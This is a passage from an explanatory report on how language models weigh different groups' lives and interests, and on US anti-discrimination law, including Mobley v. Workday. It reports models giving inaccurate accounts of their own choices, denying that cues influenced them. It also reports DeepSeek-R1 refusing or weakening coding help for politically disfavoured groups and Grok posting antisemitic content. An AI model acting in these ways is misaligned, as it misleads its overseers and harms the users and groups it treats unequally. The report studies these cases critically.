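The direction stayed the same, but the ratios shrank by about three-quarters or more. The critic doubted that the test could distinguish a ratio of 1.4 from equality. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, while the study found about ten.

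The critic suggested that the model might be comparing two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save. For example, news that doctors have saved a Nigerian from malaria is good, but news that they have saved an American also suggests that the disease may be spreading in the United States. Someone could prefer to hear the first without thinking that a Nigerian's life is worth more.

The study's first author replied that the team had designed the prompts to compare states of the world in this way, and that saying the other group dies describes a different state, so the utilities could reasonably change. The team had also tried adding the words "who would otherwise die", in case the model was reacting to the quality of health care in each country, and the ratios barely changed. But the author agreed that models don't have a single utility function, and said, without giving figures, that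 letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

This is a fair defence of the method as a way to study how models rank descriptions of the world, but it gives less support to the published conclusion about the value GPT-4o places on people's lives. Most readers would take that conclusion to be about whom the model would save.

### The same choice in a different task

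Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions altered a model's utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long extracts of computer code before each question. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. However, these correlations covered a wide range of outcomes, from an asteroid impact to the gift of a kayak. A model can rank such different outcomes consistently while its exchange rate between two nationalities changes severalfold.

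In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models could reason briefly before choosing. Their broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same across tasks, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A ratio of 3 in one task could therefore easily be 7.4 or 1.2 in another.

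In the same study, five models also chose which of two countries had, for example, cooler people or a more interesting culture. Compared with their own averages, all five leaned more towards richer countries when they had no task and more towards poorer ones when writing a video script. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured rich Western places on similar questions. Yet GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, ranked Nigerian lives above American ones. Neither result is enough to conclude that these models generally favour rich countries or poor ones.

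### One sentence can change who is saved

An employer, doctor or user may also try to influence a model's choice. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured how well such attempts work. Models from five families chose which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality (American or Nigerian) or handedness. The researchers compared each model's choices without a cue with its choices after a cue favouring one group, and after the same cue favouring the other.

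Most cues were a single sentence, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. Others included an appeal to the user's feelings, a reference to a survey, or a claim that a helpful AI assistant would favour the group. One included three examples in which someone had saved that group even though it was smaller. On average, adding a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the question was repeated without a cue.

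In 44% of the conditions where a model seemed neutral on the plain question, it responded significantly more to a cue favouring one group than to the matching cue for the other. An auditor who asked only the plain question would miss this bias. For example, a model might save men and women equally often without a cue, then save women 70% of the time when a cue favours them but men only 55% of the time when the matching cue favours men.

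An unequal response isn't necessarily prejudice. If a user says they would rather save the rich, a model may resist because the request sounds unfair, but accept the same request for the poor. Many people would do the same. The inequality still matters to a hospital or aid agency, because some users will be able to influence the model's choices more than others.

Of the cues' significant effects, 17.7% were the opposite of what was intended. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 had to save either five young people or six old people, and normally saved the six old people. After a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight attempts. When a model already favoured one group, cues against its preference backfired about twice as often as cues that supported it, so adding a sentence to correct a bias could make it worse.

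For a sample of choices from this test and a second benchmark, the researchers also asked the models whether there had been any attempt to influence them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it chose one group, as studies of hiring and personal advice also found.

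### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can either answer at once or reason first. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the two modes in five models. The test included ten moral dilemmas, each in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, religion or age. Madur counted how many dilemmas the models judged differently from one version to another.

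| Model | Instant answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The direction of the improvement fits the first author's remark about exchange rates, but all of it comes from four dilemmas across three models. The measure also doesn't record which group received the harsher verdict. The amount of reasoning varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per answer in Claude to 2,639 in Qwen.

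Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning made models less responsive to appeals to a user's wishes or feelings, but much more responsive to the three examples in the prompt. A developer who switches on reasoning to make a model fairer should therefore check any examples in the prompt, because the model may treat them as instructions about whom to favour.

### When a model can choose at random

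A lottery is a common proposal for choosing between people with equal claims, but most of these experiments don't offer one. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) includes that option in a scenario where two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. The respondent can give the kidney to either patient or have the choice made at random. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

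About 68% of the people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Models did so 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it, and most chose the random draw nearly every time. Models and people rated patients about equally to blame for their behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), but models rated it much less fair to allocate a kidney on that basis.

There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit and never used the random draw. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% of people. An earlier study by Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely chose to flip a coin. But Hosseini and colleagues found that models preferred chance under several wordings, including "flip a coin", and attribute the difference to their own scenario, in which the patients were identical apart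 from the habit.

The patients differed in their past behaviour, not in race, sex or nationality, so the study doesn't directly test the rankings in the exchange-rate experiments. It does show that a model's answer can depend on whether the prompt allows equal treatment. The kidney-exchange proposal described earlier learned from the public to favour patients who rarely drank. Given these results, replacing the public with a typical language model would probably remove much of that preference.

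A random draw between two patients is also an easier test of equality than a choice between groups of different sizes. Someone who values every life equally might draw lots between one Japanese patient and one American, but would usually save five Americans over one Japanese person. Hosseini and colleagues didn't vary the number of patients, so their results can't rule out an unequal exchange rate between lives.

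### What the AI Values Dashboard measures

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses similar forced choices to compare how models rank prominent people, companies and countries, and, less seriously, sports and Pokémon. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit whose researchers led the original study, published the rankings. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

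The questions are mostly about favour and trust. The model chooses which of two people it would rather work for, which it trusts more to do the right thing, which it would rather see gain influence, and which it cares about more. For countries, it chooses whose growing influence it would welcome more and which it trusts more to be a force for good. None of the questions is about whose life to save. A model could distrust a country's government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone else's.

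According to the methods page of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, each model sees every pair in both orders and gives a brief reason before its choice, with its reasoning mode switched off. There is no neutral option, and the analysis drops refusals. A Bradley–Terry model, the same kind that developers use to score chatbot answers, turns the choices into a strength for each name, and then into an Elo rating like those of chess players:

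Elo = 1500 + 400 × strength / ln 10

A 400-point lead means the model should choose the higher-rated name about ten times as often as the lower-rated one, or 91% of the time. Like the patient weights in the kidney-exchange study, the rating reflects how consistently the model chooses a name, not how strongly it prefers that name.

The dashboard is useful for other purposes. A model that consistently rates one company as more trustworthy than its rivals might give biased advice about which product to buy, but showing this would require testing the advice itself.

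### Values, habits of answering, and action

The exchange-rate experiments found a repeatable pattern that random error would not produce. The fitted utilities predict choices that were not used to fit them, models from several companies lean in similar directions, and GPT-4o's ranking kept its direction when the critic reworded the question.

A ranking can be consistent without reflecting values. A program that always saved people from whichever country comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent without representing anything about human welfare. A language model is more complicated, but its choices also respond to features of a prompt that are unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as whether it calls people "undocumented" or "illegal".

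Unequal answers can also have reasonable explanations. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models suggest different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries. Some variation makes sense because wages and living costs differ, although there is no agreed standard for what is fair. Unequal answers are harder to defend in a similar way when the question is whether to save someone's life.

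The evidence fits a mixture of real leanings and answering habits. Models have learned associations that make them favour some groups, but how strongly they appear to do so depends heavily on the test's format. Test results are more reliable for showing which groups a model favours than how strongly it favours them, and even which groups it favours needs checking in the task where people will use the model.

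Whether these leanings affect what models do is a separate question. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences extend beyond answers of "A" or "B", but the fire was hypothetical, so the models were only describing what they would do.

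In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first had seven models rank policies, animal species, and human lives by religion and nationality. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts, and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a nationality that the model had ranked high or low. Three other models judged the work without seeing which outcome a win would fund.

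The models didn't write better for the lives they had ranked higher. Work for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, while work done when the prompt urged the model to try hard won 76.8%. The models did take into account what the sponsor would fund, since their work got worse when the outcome was harmful.

That is good evidence that these rankings don't act as goals a model pursues. It is weaker evidence about decisions between people, since a model could write equally well for everyone and still recommend helping one group first. Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5 allow a rough comparison. In the independent analyst's test, its choices implied that about 12 white lives equalled one Black life. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, it advanced Black-named applicants only 0.7 percentage points more often than white-named ones. Choosing whom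 to interview is different from weighing lives, and Karvonen and Marks found larger hiring gaps in other models with more realistic prompts. Still, a model that applied a twelve-to-one weight to all its decisions would have shown a much larger gap in the hiring audit.

These preferences may be more likely to matter in advice about charity. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A donor would struggle to notice such a preference, because they see only one recommendation and not the one the model would have made if the people in need had come from another country.

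## Can training make a language model protect or disregard a chosen group?

The rankings of lives in the previous section mostly seem to come from training text and ordinary post-training, not from a developer's plan. A developer might want to change them, either to make a model value everyone equally or to favour some people. Several experiments show that training can change a model's stated preferences and the kind of answers it gives. It is much harder to establish that a company's training has made a model treat a particular group worse.

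### Training towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a cross-section of citizens. They drew profiles of US residents from census data and had a language model answer forced-choice questions as each person might. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to match the split in the simulated citizens' answers. On test questions, its agreement with the majority of simulated citizens rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell.

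The new preferences had some influence beyond choices between A and B: when answering open questions, the model named its highest-ranked outcome 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before the training. But the paper reports no test of whether the training changed how the model valued the lives of different groups. A real assembly might not value them equally either, since its members could favour their own compatriots.

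The assembly was also simulated, and a model is a poor substitute for the people it imitates. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model answer 193 survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One used a prompt describing the group, much like a census profile, and the other used extra training on Reddit posts from the group's forums. The extra training brought the answers to individual questions closer to the group's real answers for all ten groups.

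Neither method reproduced how opinions correlate, such as whether groups that care more about family also care more about respect for authority. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the prompted model scored 0.16 and the trained one 0.09, while two random halves of the real survey matched at 0.999. The prompted model's answers also varied far less than those of real people in the same group. A model can therefore agree with 90.6% of a simulated assembly's decisions and still differ a good deal from a real assembly.

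Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, changed a moral trade-off more directly, in toy models designed to make the relevant numbers easy to find. The models chose between a workshop that a community group had promised to run and another that would help more people. They scored each workshop by the number of people it would help, plus a bonus if it had been promised. Training had set the bonus for an ordinary promise at about 12, so the models would break one only to help more than 12 extra people. After Ji lowered the bonus to 2.5, the models broke ordinary promises whenever three to six more people would benefit, but kept them as often as before when only one or two would. Their answers to factual questions did not change.

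Ji also tried a cruder edit, which made the models choose whichever workshop helped more people. It produced the same decisions when the difference was large, but when it was small, the models no longer kept any ordinary promises. A test that included only large differences would have missed this. Researchers who train a model to protect a group also need to check decisions the training should not have changed. Ji's experiment involved promises rather than groups. Nobody knows whether such precise edits would work in an ordinary language model, which has no single visible number for a trade-off.

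### Ratings from different groups

Developers also influence a model by choosing who rates its answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more so than white participants did.

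The researchers then trained copies of seven open models on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group being compared. Models trained on women's ratings wrote answers about 3 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points.

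Training on women's ratings of toxicity had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on liberal or white participants' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity.

The study doesn't show that white or liberal raters produce better models. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished answers, and the researchers checked its scores against the judgements of human experts. Black participants had disagreed with white participants about which answers were emotionally aware, so they might have preferred the models trained on their own ratings. Testing this would require each group to rate the finished models. The researchers also measured how the models wrote, not whom they helped, so the study doesn't show that a model trained on women's ratings treats women better.

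### How pooled ratings override a minority

Most developers pool the ratings of everyone they hire, so the reward model favours the answers that the majority prefers. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the reward model scores A about 0.41 higher, and a language model trained only to maximise the score always gives answer A.

In practice, developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier answers. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, and β is the strength of the penalty, the share of A after training is:

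P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.41/β))

With the penalty β set to 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, it gives answer A about 98% of the time. Developers choose β to keep training stable, but their choice can also determine how much the model's answers reflect a minority's preference.

Pooled comparisons also ignore how much an answer matters to each person. Suppose the two groups would rate the answers like this, out of 10:

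| | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 |

The majority slightly prefers A, so A wins the pooled comparison and training favours it. But B is better on average and for the worst-served group, so a utilitarian and a supporter of maximin would both reject A.

Ali and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 proposal by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues that applies worst-group training to raters. In outline, developers estimate a separate reward for each group of raters and train the language model to raise the lowest one. This method would select B in the table. But like maximin in general, it can leave almost everyone worse off for the sake of a very small group.

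Someone also has to decide how to group the raters. In Ali and colleagues' data, people in the same demographic group often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model for all women or all conservatives would therefore override minority views within those groups.

A simpler remedy is to stop discarding disagreement before training begins. Participants disagreed about most of the answers they rated. Ali and colleagues compared several ways of combining their toxicity ratings and measured how much each reduced the toxicity of the trained models:

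| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Training on every rating probably works better than training on the majority vote because it lets the minority's ratings affect the result. If two raters find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, a majority vote records it as harmless, while an average records some toxicity. The extra data probably explains little of the advantage, since training on averages worked almost as well with only one rating per answer, the same number a majority vote leaves.

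Developers can also avoid giving everyone the same answer. Ali and colleagues describe three options from earlier work: a model that adopts a requested perspective, a model whose answers vary as much as the population's opinions do, and a model that presents several reasonable answers. Presenting several answers works well for a question about religion or politics, but it doesn't help when a model has to recommend which of two patients gets a hospital bed.

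### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Existing reward models seem to match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used seven open reward models from 2023 to score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Yang then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with how 60 demographic groups had answered.

Some reward models matched overall public opinion much more closely than others. But the order of groups from closest to furthest tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with extreme political views. Their rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and much less similar for ethnic groups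 (0.30). Prompting the models to reflect a particular group's preferences did not overcome these differences.

This result is surprising, because several studies cited by Williams and colleagues found that language models lean to the left. Yang's measure of similarity may explain part of it, because a reward model that gave every answer about the same score would look most like the most evenly divided group, whatever that group believed. Sharing a group's opinions is also different from protecting its members, and the survey questions did not test how the reward models score an answer that would harm someone.

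### DeepSeek's code for disfavoured groups

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports a possible case of a model giving worse help to politically disfavoured groups. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers gave it 50 programming tasks and varied a description of who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. Another language model graded the code. A person checked 85 of its grades and found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

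When the prompt didn't say where the code would be used, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained serious security flaws. The rate was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike says that mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans, also led to significantly less secure code. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports earlier results, in which the rate rose from about 23% to more than 42% for projects linked to Islamic State, which Western governments also oppose.

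DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and planned the code in detail, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app or online service, so an outside filter can't have caused the refusals. These refusals are the clearest evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treated a group differently because of something it learned in training.

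The evidence about insecure code is weaker. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike selected its most striking results, because the company gives an exact rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, the true difference for the Tibetan control system could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike also tested more than 100 descriptions, a few of which would show a gap by chance.

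*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by a researcher using the name gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to repeat the result. gersonkroiz and a collaborator tested two of the sensitive descriptions and a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. But 100 answers per description are too few to detect an 8-point gap reliably. Their grader also judged about 85% of the code vulnerable even with no sensitive description, which left little room for an increase. They warned that their own method might be at fault, partly because CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment. The failed attempt therefore weakens CrowdStrike's finding but does not refute it.

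If the gap is real, it could have several causes. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* lists deliberate sabotage as one possibility. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, said people had worried about this kind of behaviour "largely without evidence", according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code.

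CrowdStrike suggests the gap is a side effect of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to comply could have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and those associations might have lowered the quality of its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

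The training data could also have caused these differences, even without any political training. Code connected with Tibet may be scarce or poor, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote its most secure code for projects in the United States. But this doesn't easily explain the results for Falun Gong, which has its headquarters in the United States.

Researchers could test some of these explanations, because DeepSeek has published the base model it used to build DeepSeek-R1. If the base model already writes worse code for these groups, the cause is probably the original training text. If the gap appears only after post-training, the political explanation becomes more likely. Even then, researchers couldn't tell from the models alone whether DeepSeek intended the gap.

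### Grok in July 2025

A company can also change how a model talks about a group without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI responded by removing posts and blocking hate speech before Grok could publish it.

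xAI traced the posts to instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update on July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. It then removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier. The new version told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

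Musk gave other explanations. On July 9 he said Grok had been too willing to do what users asked. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that on July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

These accounts are compatible. The timing suggests that the instructions triggered the posts. But the published instruction about political incorrectness didn't mention Jewish people, so the model must have learned from its training text to connect that kind of request with antisemitism. Czopek also concludes that Grok's training and source material probably contributed. xAI could have measured how much they contributed by giving the same instructions to other models.

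None of these accounts suggests that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, though the company did choose to make it less cautious. Antisemitic posts harm Jewish people, but they don't show whether Grok also gave Jewish users worse advice. Results on one measure of bias can also be a poor guide to results on another. Grok 4 Fast, a newer version, was the exception in the previous section because it valued lives about equally.

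### Written rules on equal treatment

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes equal treatment of individuals and protection of vulnerable groups among the values for Claude to weigh. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, OpenAI asked for consistent reasoning, tone and factual standards across demographic groups, unless a user or developer lawfully asks for something else.

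These principles leave many questions open. Protecting a vulnerable group can mean giving its members extra help, which may conflict with treating everyone equally. Consistent standards don't settle which patient should get the only available bed. Neither document assigns groups specific weights that an auditor could compare with a model's decisions.

The tests described earlier suggest that the companies' models follow such principles in some settings but not others. In hiring tests, racial gaps were small or absent with short prompts but larger with realistic ones. When forced to choose whose lives to save, some of the models strongly favoured certain races.

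None of these results measures the effect of the rules themselves. The Claude models in these tests came out before the 2026 constitution, and outsiders can't compare a model trained on a set of rules with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Anthropic and OpenAI could run and publish that comparison.

Another objection, from Ali and colleagues, is that a developer who writes fixed principles in advance bypasses public disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. That criticism is fair, but pooled ratings also impose the majority's values, and they do so less visibly. Members of a religious minority can read a published rule and object to it, but they can't easily find out that, say, 60% of a company's raters preferred an answer they would have found insulting.

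### Training concern for animals

Work on animal welfare offers some of the most direct evidence that training can change whose interests a model considers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that described AI assistants as naturally compassionate towards animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers.

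The researchers then asked both models 26 new questions about farming, wildlife, research and other situations that affect animals. Another model checked the answers against criteria such as whether they considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful options. The model trained on documents met 77% of the criteria, and the one trained on questions and answers met 40%.

The comparison doesn't show that documents are a better format. The documents were much longer, so the model trained on them learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. The grader may also have favoured that model, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When the researchers had other companies' models write the documents, scores were 8 to 9 points lower. Gemini may have written better training material, or it may have given higher marks to answers resembling its own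 writing.

Concern for animals also seemed to extend to people. On a separate set of 15 questions, a model trained on the animal documents showed significantly more compassion for humans than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. The difference remained after further training on unrelated tasks. If this result holds in larger models, teaching a model to care about a neglected group doesn't have to make it care less about everyone else. But the questions measured compassion without making the model choose between a person and an animal.

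The advantage of training on documents did not last. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the model trained on documents scored 48% and the other model scored 42%. After 5,000 examples, both scored about 52%. The model trained on documents now showed much less concern for animals, while the other had improved, perhaps because it had become better at answering questions in general.

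Commercial post-training uses far more than 5,000 examples, so a developer could add concern for a group at one stage and unintentionally remove it at the next. The developer would need to test the finished model, even if an earlier version had passed. The order of training may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught concern for animals to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. They cite work by Tice and colleagues, who started with base models and found that the effects of similar documents lasted through later training.

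## What does the law require of systems that treat groups differently?

A developer who tests a finished model and finds a gap between groups needs to know whether the gap is illegal and whether correcting it would be. No US federal statute specifically addresses discrimination by AI, so courts apply older civil rights laws. Under these laws, an employer may be liable for disparate treatment or disparate impact whether a person or a program screens applicants.

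### How the two legal tests apply to software

A disparate treatment claim doesn't require a disparity of any minimum size. If an employer tells a screener to mark down applicants over 50, even one person rejected for that reason may have a claim. The law is less clear when a language model has only learned to respond differently to names, as in the hiring audits, because disparate treatment requires intent. Courts have not settled whether an employer that learns of the resulting gap and keeps using the model intends it.

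A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court created the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the aptitude-test case from the first section, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Employers usually defend themselves by showing business need, but in age cases they have the easier task of showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

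The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to decide whether a difference in selection rates is large enough to matter. They divide each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The screener in the first section advanced 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. It would have to advance at least 24 of every 100 women to pass.

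The rule is easy to apply but crude, as some invented cases show:

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Problem with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 (fails) | Selecting one more woman would make the rates equal |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.83 (passes) | The gap is far too large to be chance |
| 90 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 0.81 (passes) | The employer rejects women 2.7 times as often |

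Courts consider statistical significance as well as the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates. A hiring process with several stages can fall below the rule's 0.8 threshold even if every stage is above it. If women's pass rate is 0.85 times men's at the résumé screen and again at the interview, it is 0.72 times men's for the whole process.

### When a correction may be discrimination

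Suppose the employer fixes its screener by requiring a score of 70 from men and 66 from women. This would even out the selection rates, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds, one of the simplest technical corrections, are therefore very risky legally in US hiring.

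Discarding a test because of its results can also be illegal. The city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The court did not decide whether the city had also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes Justice Scalia's warning that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

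But the same ruling allows employers to consider, before they use a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair chance. If a developer compares men with women and finds that a screener penalises career breaks, which don't predict performance, the developer can delete that feature for all applicants. The new rule then treats men and women alike. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that many ways of removing bias from algorithms are similar to this and should not count as disparate treatment. The internal edit that Karvonen and Marks tested seems fairly safe on this view, because it applies the same operation to every résumé.

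Going further has become riskier. In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend a programme by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In a closely watched US case about hiring software, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that companies using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

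Workday supplies software to employers, so the court first had to decide whether applicants could sue the company. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage. The agency later deleted the guidance it had relied on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

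In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to sue together in a collective action, so that Mobley's lawyers could notify others and invite them to join. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants.

On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, says she allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly did the screening from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities by using stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies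 In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that under California law Workday could be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Lin dismissed a claim for Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

The court did not find in any of these rulings that Workday's software discriminated. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge considering a motion to dismiss asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if everything they allege were true. Workday says the claims are false, that its tools consider only qualifications, and that its customers make the decisions.

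On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. Employers switch these features on and configure them separately, and only 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one. The plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from the employers that had not.

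The argument about who was scored is a strong reason not to hear everyone's claims in a single case. The similar outcomes are much weaker evidence. People joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so their declarations would describe rejections by employers with and without the features even if the software was biased. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert gave no opinion on causation.

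Workday has tested its products for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Lin will hear both of Workday's November requests on March 9, 2027.

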